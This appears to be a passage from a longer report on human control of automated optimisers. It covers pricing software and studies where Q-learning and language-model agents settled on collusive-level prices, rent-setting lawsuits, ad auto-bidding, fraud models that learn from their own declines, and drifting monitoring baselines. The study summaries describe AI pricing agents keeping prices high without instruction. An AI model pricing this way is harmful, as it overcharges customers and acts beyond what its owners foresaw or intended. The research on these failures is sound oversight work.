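The Google engineers who set Autopilot's penalties chose the software's goal and let it set the memory limits. Many governments divide monetary policy in a similar way. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can decide what monetary policy is for, such as whether stable prices matter more than stable output. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue a goal, for example by raising interest rates. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence. Its contract with the government stated the inflation goal, and the bank decided how to meet it.

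Debelle and Fischer favoured this arrangement. Across 17 industrial countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law gave the central bank a goal of monetary stability and control over its instruments, although some estimates were imprecise. If the same division works for software, the people who choose a tuner's objective keep the control that matters.

### Why the division works for central banks

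Anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's published target. In his 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle said that a target lets people hold the bank to account "in close to real time". Central banks also publish their reasons, and their officials answer questions from elected politicians. The banks make few decisions. The Bank of England's committee normally votes on interest rates eight times a year, so a parliamentary committee can discuss every vote.

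The owner of a pricing program can easily measure profit, but the program may change thousands of prices a day without giving reasons. Customers usually can't see the objective or vote on it. Stripe's "maximise revenue" setting doesn't come with a number that a merchant could check.

A central banker also has concerns that are not in the contract. Debelle and Fischer discuss a theoretical contract that cuts a governor's pay in proportion to inflation. It works well if the governor already cares about output as much as society does. Otherwise, the government has to write output into the contract too. A pricing program follows only the objective it is given, so its owner always has to write in any other concerns. Debelle and Fischer worried that even a human governor might focus too much on inflation and too little on the recessions that fighting it can cause.

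### Two policies with the same profit

Suppose a pharmacy sells a medicine that costs it $10. It has 100 customers who can easily shop around and 100 who are housebound and depend on its deliveries. All 100 customers who can shop around will buy at $15, but only 50 will buy at $20. All 100 housebound customers will buy at $20, but only 50 will buy at $30.

| Policy | Mobile customers | Housebound customers | Total profit |
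|---|---|---|---|
| One price | 50 buy at $20, profit $500 | 100 buy at $20, profit $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Two prices | 100 buy at $15, profit $500 | 50 buy at $30, profit $1,000 | $1,500 |

Both policies also produce 150 sales and $3,000 in revenue, so a manager who watches profit, sales and revenue would see no difference. But under the two-price policy, 50 housebound patients go without their medicine. A tuner set to maximise profit might pick either policy, depending on which prices it tried first. If the two-price policy earned one dollar more, a perfect optimiser would always pick it.

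The objective is under-specified because it leaves open a choice the pharmacy's owner would care about. She could fix this problem without reducing profit by adding a rule that housebound patients never pay more than other customers, but she would have to think of the rule first.

An objective can also go wrong because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Some central banks used to target money supply growth to control inflation. The method stopped working well, and Debelle quotes a Canadian governor's explanation: "We didn't abandon monetary targets, they abandoned us". Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people rely on it for control.

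Similarly, a shop that wants loyal customers might set its tuner to maximise this month's profit. Over the range of prices the shop has normally charged, profit and loyalty may rise and fall together. But a tuner that searches widely enough will probably find prices that raise this month's profit by exploiting regular customers, who then leave next year, and a better optimiser is more likely to find such prices.

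### Simulated sellers that settled on high prices

Researchers can test how far an objective determines a policy by giving the same objective to many copies of a program. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with pairs of simulated sellers. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores for every price in every situation. The situation was the pair of prices that the sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updated one score:

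new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit + d × best score in the next situation).

Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on future profit, normally 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to the highest-scoring price almost every time. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

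A gain of 0% means the sellers compete fully, and 100% means they earn as much as a monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. Lowering d to 0.35 reduced it to 16%, so changing the objective did have a large effect.

However, identical programs with identical objectives ended up with different policies. In one set of 1,000 sessions, both sellers settled on the same constant price 28% of the time and on two different constant prices 37% of the time. In the rest, their prices kept moving in cycles.

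Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. But forcing one seller to raise its price also made the other cut its price, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. They also calculated each seller's best response to its rival, which would have increased its profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers therefore kept their prices high because they had never found the better strategy, not because the threat of punishment deterred them.

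For human control, this is more troubling than a learned cartel would be. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its policy. An owner who asked for maximum profit and then worked out the most profitable response to the rival would have predicted the wrong prices. The prices also depended on which programs were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different runs and switched off learning, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%.

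The tuning rule also affects the policy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison by Asker and colleagues of two versions of Q-learning, both with profit as the objective. Sellers' prices were competitive when the programs had data on what every possible price would have earned, but higher when the programs learned only from the prices they had actually charged. An owner who bought the software might not know which version she had.

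These simulations may not describe real markets well. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning is also slow. At a typical setting, Calvano's programs took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years for a seller that changes its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise much earlier.

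### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, lists four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in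 the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office may pay for software regardless of conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

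Margins didn't rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted it, but didn't rise when only some did. If the software had only made stations better at predicting demand, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

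In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a two-station area had adopted the software. That delay fits the idea that the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, and put the share of adopters at 30% and the average rise in margins at 9%. Both estimates evidently depend on how the researchers identify adopters, but the result for areas where every station adopted barely changed between versions. A brand might also have changed other things when it introduced the software, although that would not easily explain why the neighbour's adoption mattered so much.

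Station owners who bought the software presumably wanted more profit, and on average they got it. They may not have wanted or expected a policy of no longer competing with the station across the road. According to Clark and Ershov, software developers say most adopters let the programs run without human intervention.

### Language models as price setters

A seller that uses a language model states the objective in ordinary words, which might seem to give people more control over the result. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about immediate profit. Two agents with the long-term objective settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while two with the short-term objective priced competitively. People who write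 the objective can therefore change prices substantially, in the direction economic theory predicts.

A seller can't tell from its own prompt where prices will end up, because that also depends on its competitors, and it rarely knows what software they use or what they have asked it to do. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when two patient agents competed, 10% when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and only 2–8% when it faced a Q-learning program. With three patient agents the figure rose to 36%, and with five it fell to 3%.

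Seemingly technical details also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared several ways of connecting language models to a simulated market. In one, the agents received the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. When these agents competed with each other, they kept prices high. In another, the agents received a summary of past results and issued a new set of price probabilities every 25 periods. Prices then moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its prompt.

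### Rent-setting software in court

Real disputes have mostly concerned software that many competitors share. RealPage sells programs that help landlords set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements don't resolve whether the allegations were true. The defendants deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

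Public authorities have brought their own cases. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage has settled with the federal government and argues that the settlement ends the states' claims against it, but the states disagree (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

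These cases don't establish that it is illegal for independent programs to learn to charge high prices. Keppo and colleagues describe the federal case as an attack on information-sharing between competitors, whereas Calvano's sellers shared only publicly visible prices. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that breaking competition law in most countries requires some form of agreement, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not normally violate it. The settlements do show that a landlord can end up paying for a policy that its supplier's software helped produce, whether or not the landlord foresaw it.

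Proponents of pricing software say it also benefits customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that it makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. In the 2021 draft of the German petrol study, the highest prices at stations without local competitors fell after the stations adopted the software. Maximizing profit is compatible with both results and with the 40% rise in margins elsewhere.

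### Automated ad bidding

Advertisers used to enter bids by hand, such as one for each group of search words. With automated bidding, an advertiser states a goal and some limits, and software bids in each auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes several versions. An advertiser may set a daily budget and ask for as many clicks as possible. She may instead ask for as many sales as possible at a target average cost, or set a target return, meaning the value of sales for each dollar of advertising.

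Take an advertiser who sets a target of $50 per sale. Before each auction, the software predicts the probability, v, that showing the ad will lead to a sale. If the price of an ad doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, the best bid is

bid = (target + 1/α) × v.

α measures how many more sales the campaign would gain if the advertiser allowed one more dollar of cost. It can't be known in advance, so the software estimates it from past data and keeps adjusting it. α is therefore one of the parameters the tuner controls, while the advertiser controls the target.

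Under this formula, the software can bid more than the advertiser's target for a sale. Suppose her target is $50, and she can get 10 sales at $30 each and 10 more at $70 each. All 20 cost $1,000, an average of exactly $50, so the software buys them all. Each of the second 10 sales costs $20 more than the target, so α is 1/20 and 1/α is $20. For an ad with a 2% chance of producing a sale, the software bids (50 + 20) × 0.02 = $1.40. An advertiser who thought her target was a maximum would expect a bid of $1.

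If each sale earns her $60 before advertising costs, the last 10 sales lose $10 each. Her total profit is 20 × $60 − $1,000 = $200. She would have made 10 × ($60 − $30) = $300 by buying only the 10 cheaper sales. The software has met her target and maximised her sales, but it has reduced her profit by a third.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe another objective that would avoid this, maximising the value of the sales minus the cost of the ads. The software would then bid $60 × v and skip the expensive sales. The advertiser would have to say what a sale is worth in money, which Aggarwal and colleagues note can be difficult. Many advertisers may choose a target because they don't know that figure.

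Automated bidding also takes away the advertiser's control over individual bids. When she set bids by hand, she could bid less for a search phrase if she knew that people who used it tended to send back what they bought. A target cost per sale treats every sale as equally good. A target return restores some of her control because it accounts for how much each sale is worth. However, *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) points out that the platform predicts the relative value of ad slots, and the advertiser's target only scales all those values up or down. She can make the software bid more or less overall, but the platform's predictions determine which slots it prefers.

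According to Aggarwal and colleagues, automated bidding performs better than manual bidding because it can use predictions about each ad in real time. That is plausible, since nobody can calculate thousands of bids a second by hand. But Google earns money from the ads it sells, so a trial run by advertisers would be more convincing. An advertiser could randomly assign some cities to automated bidding and others to manual bidding, with the same budget, and compare profits in her own accounts. She should also leave some cities without ads to estimate how many people would have bought anyway. Otherwise, she could credit the software with those sales, and a tuner that maximises recorded sales would tend to target such people.

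### Testing whether an objective is enough

A firm can test how much its objective determines its pricing policy by running its tuner many times in simulation, keeping the objective fixed while varying the starting prices, the tuning rule and the competitors' software. If every run ends with nearly the same prices for each group of customers, the objective probably determines the policy in that market. The prices set by Calvano's sellers and Keppo's language models would vary too much between runs to pass this test.

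Some variation might not matter if the people who chose the objective could predict it. The forecasting test for managers who change a risk setting would work here too. They would forecast the price each group will pay, how the program will respond when a rival cuts its price, and the advertising cost of the most expensive sale. The pharmacy's owner would pass if she foresaw the $30 price for housebound patients and either accepted it or ruled it out. The advertiser with the $50 target would fail if she didn't expect to pay $70 for a sale.

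Simulations can miss competitors' real behaviour, so the firm would need to compare the same forecasts with live results over a long enough period. In Germany, margins in the two-station areas didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so a station owner who checked her forecast six months after installing it might have found it accurate.

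## Can a system that learns from its own decisions see its mistakes? Payment fraud

A card issuer can't check its fraud predictions for the payments it declines, because a refused payment never leads to a dispute. A tuner that learns from past payments therefore lacks most of the evidence about its wrong declines. In petrol pricing, by contrast, a station's owner can compare her margins with her forecast, though she may have to wait a year.

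### From a score to a decision

A fraud model learns from past payments which details tend to precede a dispute. Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud software, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, gives two examples: whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, and how often the card was declined in the past day. Stripe's model combined thousands of such details into a score, and a threshold turned the score into a decision.

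According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the software takes less than 100 milliseconds to decide whether to block a payment, roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the software would wrongly block about 999 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

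Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* how companies such as their employer, Booking.com, combine the model with rules that investigators write. A new kind of attack may get past the model at first, so an investigator writes a rule to stop it until the model learns to recognise it. The system can also ask a customer for more proof of identity.

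Fraud models get worse over time because the behavior they were trained on changes. Customers shop differently during holidays, and fraudsters change their methods when a system blocks them, then occasionally retry old ones. The company can also cause changes. If it improves the fraud check at login, different fraudsters will reach the payment page. Researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and what it predicts. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent payments, which Tax and colleagues say online businesses can do every day.

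### Quick labels and late labels

Retraining requires labels, which record whether each payment was fraudulent. Much early research assumed that these labels arrived the next day. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues developed a more realistic set-up with an industrial partner.

In their set-up, fixed rules block the most obvious frauds, and the model ranks the payments that went through. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, up to 100 a day in the main tests, and record what they find. These labels arrive quickly, but the rest arrive late because cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraud and dispute it. After a fixed period, the system counts every undisputed payment as genuine, including any fraud that the cardholder never noticed.

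The quick labels are up to date but cover only payments that the model already considered risky, while the late labels cover nearly all payments but may reflect methods that fraudsters have abandoned. If the system pools the two, the quick labels have little influence because the late ones far outnumber them. The larger of the study's two datasets contains about 185,000 payments a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each kind of label and averaged the two models' fraud probabilities.

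They tested this on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders between 2013 and 2015. When late labels took a week to arrive, 37 of every 100 cards that investigators checked in the larger dataset were fraudulent with the combined method, compared with 25 with a single model trained on the pooled labels. With a delay of 15 days, the combined method found 38 per 100, while a model retrained only on late labels found 24, hardly better than the 23 found by a model that was never retrained.

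The researchers also tried a standard statistical correction for the unrepresentative quick labels, but it didn't improve the alerts. It gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, which were the most useful ones to learn from.

Investigators in this set-up can rewrite the fixed rules but can't edit the model. They influence it only through the labels they supply, and the model's ranking determines which cards they check.

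### Predicting errors before the labels arrive

Labels can take much longer than two weeks to arrive. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues put the delay at one to six months in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, a 2025 paper from Mastercard. They call it a "blind period", in which a model can deteriorate without anyone noticing.

Their system, PRODEM, adds a second model that predicts which of the first model's decisions will prove wrong. The first model must be simple enough to answer almost instantly, but the second can be larger and slower. PRODEM adds up the predicted errors to estimate how many genuine payments the first model flags and how much fraud it catches. It typically raises an alarm if the estimated number of false positives rises more than 25% above its starting level or the estimated share of fraud value caught falls more than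 25% below its starting level.

Sethi and colleagues used two datasets, each covering nine months. One had more than three million card transactions a month, and the other about five million accounts. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third month, then tested both on the remaining six.

| Result over the six test months | Card transactions | Accounts |
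|---|---|---|
| False positives, actual change | +201% | +173% |
| False positives, PRODEM's estimate | +170% | +144% |
| Share of fraud value caught, actual change | −56% | −32% |
| Share of fraud value caught, PRODEM's estimate | −34% | −51% |
| Month of PRODEM's alarm | 4 | 4 |
| Month of the earliest alarm from four other methods | 5 | 5 |

A month's warning is valuable when false positives are going to triple. But both fraud models deteriorated, so the tests provide little evidence of how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was still performing well. About a third of the individual cases it predicted to be errors were not. In live use, the second model would also have to wait for labels, so it would learn from errors that were months old.

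Some failures cannot be detected without labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans. He changed which loans went bad without changing the borrowers' details, and four monitors of the details and scores registered exactly zero change. PRODEM has the same limitation, because its second model uses the same details as the first. If fraudsters learn to place orders that look just like those of honest customers, its estimates will stay the same while losses rise.

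### The cost of four weeks of validation

After a company notices drift and retrains its model, it may still want people to check the new version before using it. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured the effect of waiting at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and quality checks and manual validation take another 28. The bank's security policy also prohibits models from learning continuously from live data.

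The researchers used about 1.09 million transactions spanning 5.6 years. Their model, a substitute for the bank's real one, predicted whether a transaction was accepted or refused, a broader task than detecting fraud. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The best retraining method scored 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them.

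The researchers estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected roughly 1,100 of the approximately 690,000 in the test. Validation accounts for only part of that, since the bank would have to wait for labels anyway. However, retraining didn't improve the model much in the first place. Simonetto and colleagues found that ignoring the delays overstated its benefit by up to 40%. At that upper figure, the delays removed more than a quarter of the possible gain.

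This loss from waiting for human approval is modest, and the study didn't count any bad models that validation might have stopped. The loss can be much larger where conditions change quickly. The researchers also tested a model that predicted every half-hour whether electricity prices would rise or fall. With the same 38-day delay, no retraining method beat leaving the original model alone. With a total delay of 10 days, frequent retraining did help.

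### Payments that never get a label

Faster labels would shorten the blind period but wouldn't reveal what would have happened if a declined payment had gone through. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the system's own decisions prevent some outcomes from being observed. An investigator can phone a cardholder about a suspicious payment, but most automatic declines are never followed up with a call.

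Manapat describes how Stripe trained a fraud model, began blocking payments with it, and a year later trained a replacement in the same way on newer data. The replacement was much worse. Manapat says this was mainly because the first model had blocked many of the payments needed to train its replacement, and less because fraudsters had adapted.

A tuner can also become stricter because its own decisions remove evidence. Suppose an issuer divides its customers into 100 groups, each making 100 payments a month with a true fraud rate of 2%. Each month, the tuner recalculates each group's fraud rate from that month's payments and declines all payments from any group at 5% or more.

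By bad luck alone, about five groups will have at least five frauds in the first month. The tuner then declines all their payments, so it gets no new outcomes and keeps its old estimate of their fraud rate. If a group has unusually few frauds, the tuner goes on approving its payments and soon corrects the estimate. Only errors that lead to declines become permanent. After a year, the tuner would have shut out nearly half of the groups. Fraud losses would have fallen, and the company's records would contain no evidence of a wrong decline. A tuner that used more than a month of data would wrongly shut out groups less often, but it still couldn't correct the mistake.

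Selective labels also undermine attempts to treat groups equally. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) tested separate thresholds for younger and older customers, chosen to give both groups the same rate of false alarms. It concluded that such a system can't be relied on to stay fair until selective labels are dealt with.

One possible response is to estimate the missing outcomes. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at eBay with 2.06 million labelled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabelled blocked ones. A language model wrote part of the system's objective, the reward function, which is the code that scores each decision during training. For blocked payments, this code relied mainly on the newest fraud model's score and the type of buyer.

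The researchers tested the resulting policy on four later months. When it caught 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the value it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47% for eBay's existing score. People can also read the policy's code and see which information it uses. But the test needed payments with known outcomes, so it couldn't show whether the policy was right about payments that eBay had blocked. The newest fraud model may share the mistakes of earlier models, and Qu and colleagues warn that their method can pass on old bias. They recommend human review and a way for buyers to seek redress.

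### Letting some payments through at random

A more reliable remedy is to approve a few of the payments the system would normally decline. Suppose an issuer is about to decline 10,000 payments and lets 1% of them through at random. If 30 of those 100 turn out to be legitimate, about 3,000 of the 10,000 were legitimate. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from 2,100 to 3,900.

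The other 70 payments are frauds, and the issuer loses $6,650 on them at the earlier example's $95 per missed fraud. The result also doesn't show that the threshold is too strict, because at that example's 5% cut-off the issuer should still decline a group of payments that is 70% fraudulent. The issuer learns more from payments just above the cut-off, where it may be turning away 19 honest customers to stop one fraud.

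Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment then stands for others like it:

weight = 1 / probability of release.

A payment with a 20% chance of release counts as five payments, and one with a 5% chance counts as 20. In his example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the threshold, and the company releases 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those prove fraudulent, an estimated 80,000 payments above the threshold are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below it, so the threshold catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Staff can use the same records to see how other thresholds or new models would have performed.

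The method has practical problems. A payment released on a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so a single one can swing the results, as happened at Stripe. Fraudsters also retry after a decline. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice for the whole checkout session.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) showed in a simulated example that random release can correct errors even when nobody knows which customers the system is wrongly refusing. According to the paper, random release can be expensive when few of the refused cases are good ones, and the system needs enough examples from the excluded group before its predictions change. Insurers face a similar choice because they discover fraud only in claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies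 for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the trade-off between catching familiar frauds and learning about new ones.

A processor that releases blocked payments at random can leave merchants with the losses, because it takes the money back from them when a cardholder disputes a payment. Yet all its merchants benefit from a better model. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month. It would be fair to use such a budget to refund the merchants who lost money. Without any random release, undetected errors harm honest customers whose payments fail and the merchants that lose their business.

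Asking for more proof of identity could be a cheaper way to find some honest customers. It wouldn't replace the random sample, because an honest customer who gives up looks the same in the data as a fraudster who can't pass the check.

### Retraining on a schedule, on a trigger or continuously

A company can retrain its model at fixed intervals, retrain it when there are signs of drift, or update it after every labelled payment. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings. The table gives average accuracy on simulated data after drift began, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

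| When the model is retrained | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When errors exceed a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When a statistical test detects drift | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The error threshold often used up its retrainings on random variation before the real change came, while the statistical test missed most gradual change. Dasari also tried the test on a public fraud dataset, where it used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 set-ups because fraud was so rare that the measured error rate fluctuated.

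Models that updated after every case did about equally well with any retraining policy, or with none. But Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that every label arrived immediately, which is far from true in payment fraud. Continuous updating also leaves no time for a person to approve a change, and it doesn't show whether declined payments were fraudulent.

Simonetto and colleagues got better results from triggers than from fixed schedules. One drift detector performed better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. Schedules did best with seven retrainings or fewer, and neither approach had a clear advantage between seven and 22. Dasari never allowed more than 20 retrainings, so the two studies are compatible. A bank that validates one model at a time for four weeks can introduce about 13 new models a year, so a fixed schedule is a sensible default.

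### When to freeze, and what else people decide

Sometimes retraining is the wrong response. If a software fault starts recording dollar amounts in cents, the data will appear to drift, and a model retrained on them will learn from the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that retrains only when it has detected drift, enough labels have arrived and performance has measurably fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person. It tries each new model in two stages before full use and rolls back to the earlier version if the new one fails. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, it blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit expires.

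Across 13 data streams, the system didn't rank significantly above or below any of the simpler policies when the penalty for retraining was low. When the penalty for one retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved results on 11 streams. At higher penalties, the full system beat three simple policies on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the system rolled back but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. A company therefore can't yet assume that an automatic rule will freeze a model at the right time. An engineer may know that a data feed broke last night, which the model's error rate may not reveal.

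People also make several other choices that determine what the loop can learn:

- what a wrong decline and a missed fraud cost, and whose losses count
- how many declined payments to release, and who pays for the resulting fraud
- how long to wait before treating an undisputed payment as genuine
- how many investigators to employ. In one test by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, checking 300 cards a day instead of 100 raised detection from 40% to 48% of the maximum possible.

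Complaints from merchants and customers can also reveal errors. But many customers whose payments are declined never complain, so complaints don't show how common an error is.

### A trial that could settle the question

An issuer could test whether the loop needs human supervision by randomly dividing its customers into three groups. In the first, the tuner would learn only from payments it had approved. In the second, it would also learn from a random sample of payments it would otherwise have declined. The third would work like the second, except that staff could change the threshold, reject a new model or freeze retraining.

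Independent staff would release a separate random sample of declined payments in every group and withhold the outcomes from the tuners. They would use this sample to compare wrong declines, including among smaller groups such as travellers. Releasing about 350 payments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of declined payments that were honest. If 70% of the released payments were fraudulent and each fraud cost $95, the sample would cost about $23,000 per group. Reliable results for travellers alone would require a larger sample.

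The trial should last well over a year, so that late labels arrive and the tuners have time to learn from their own decisions. Engineers could also corrupt a data feed in an offline copy of each system, and simulate frauds that look exactly like honest purchases. If the second group matched the third on fraud losses, wrong declines and recovery from these failures, the issuer would have good reason to let the loop run without routine supervision, provided it kept the random sample. If only the third group recovered, the issuer would know it still needed people who could step in.

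## Can an alarm that sets its own baseline miss a slow failure? IT monitoring

Monitoring software can record every reading from every machine, but it still needs a way to identify which readings are normal. Many products work this out from recent data and revise it every day or every few minutes. The result is called a dynamic baseline, and the software sets its alarms against it. If a system deteriorates slowly enough, the deterioration can become part of the baseline.

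### Why operators gave up fixed thresholds

An engineer can set alarms by hand for a few servers, such as a warning whenever one uses more than 80% of its memory. But by 2000, WebTV, a Microsoft business that offered internet access through television sets, had hundreds of computers running thousands of copies of its programs for more than a million subscribers. Brutlag explained in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring* that even an accomplished technician couldn't watch all the measurements these systems produced.

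A single threshold also suits some hours better than others. Suppose a website handles 1,000 requests a minute at noon and 100 at 4 a.m. An alarm set at "fewer than 80" would miss a fall to 300 at noon, while one set at "fewer than 500" would go off every night. O'Reilly's *Practical Anomaly Detection for Monitoring* gives this as one reason to abandon fixed thresholds, along with differences between machines and changes in workload.

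False alarms can cause engineers to miss real ones. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a gaming platform where more than ten thousand rules produced 300,000 alerts a day, over three a second. According to *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, engineers who get too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including some that matter.

### How a dynamic baseline works

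Brutlag used Holt-Winters forecasting, which splits a measurement into a level, a trend and a seasonal adjustment for the time of day:

forecast = level + trend + seasonal adjustment.

After each reading, the software moves all three parts slightly towards what the reading suggests. For the level, the formula is

new level = a × (reading − seasonal adjustment) + (1 − a) × (old level + trend),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the level adapts. The software also keeps an average of how far its forecasts have recently missed at each time of day. By default, it tolerates readings within twice that distance of the forecast. If it expects 400 and usually misses by 30, the tolerance band runs from 340 to 460.

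By default, the software raises an alarm only when seven of the last nine readings fall outside the band, which takes at least half an hour if readings arrive every five minutes. The software also needs two full cycles, usually two days, to learn the pattern and the size of its own errors. Brutlag saw the method as a way to screen measurements for a technician, who would still judge whether anything was wrong.

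Current products follow the same steps. The software described in Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* learns daily patterns from ten days of data and weekly ones from three weeks. In Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection*, the software recalculates each threshold daily from the past seven days:

threshold = 99th percentile + n × (75th percentile − 25th percentile).

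The user chooses n. By default, an alert requires three minutes above the threshold within any five.

### A rise too slow to set off the alarm

Take a simpler baseline, an exponential average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.1:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × reading.

A measurement holds steady at 100, then starts to rise by 1 a day. The alarm sounds if a reading is more than 15 above the previous day's baseline.

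| Day | Reading | Previous baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 110 | 103.5 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 131 | 121.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 190.0 | 10.0 |

Each day the measurement rises by 1 and the baseline closes a tenth of the gap between them. The gap stops growing at 1 / 0.1 = 10, where the two changes cancel out. The alarm therefore never sounds, although the measurement doubles in 100 days. A fixed threshold of 130 would have triggered an alarm on day 31.

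The gap settles at the daily rise divided by the weight, so this alarm can detect only a rise of more than 1.5 a day. If the weight were halved to 0.05, the gap would grow towards 20 and the alarm would sound on day 28. But the baseline would take longer to adjust to legitimate changes. If a new product permanently raised the measurement by 30, the alarm would sound for 14 days instead of seven.

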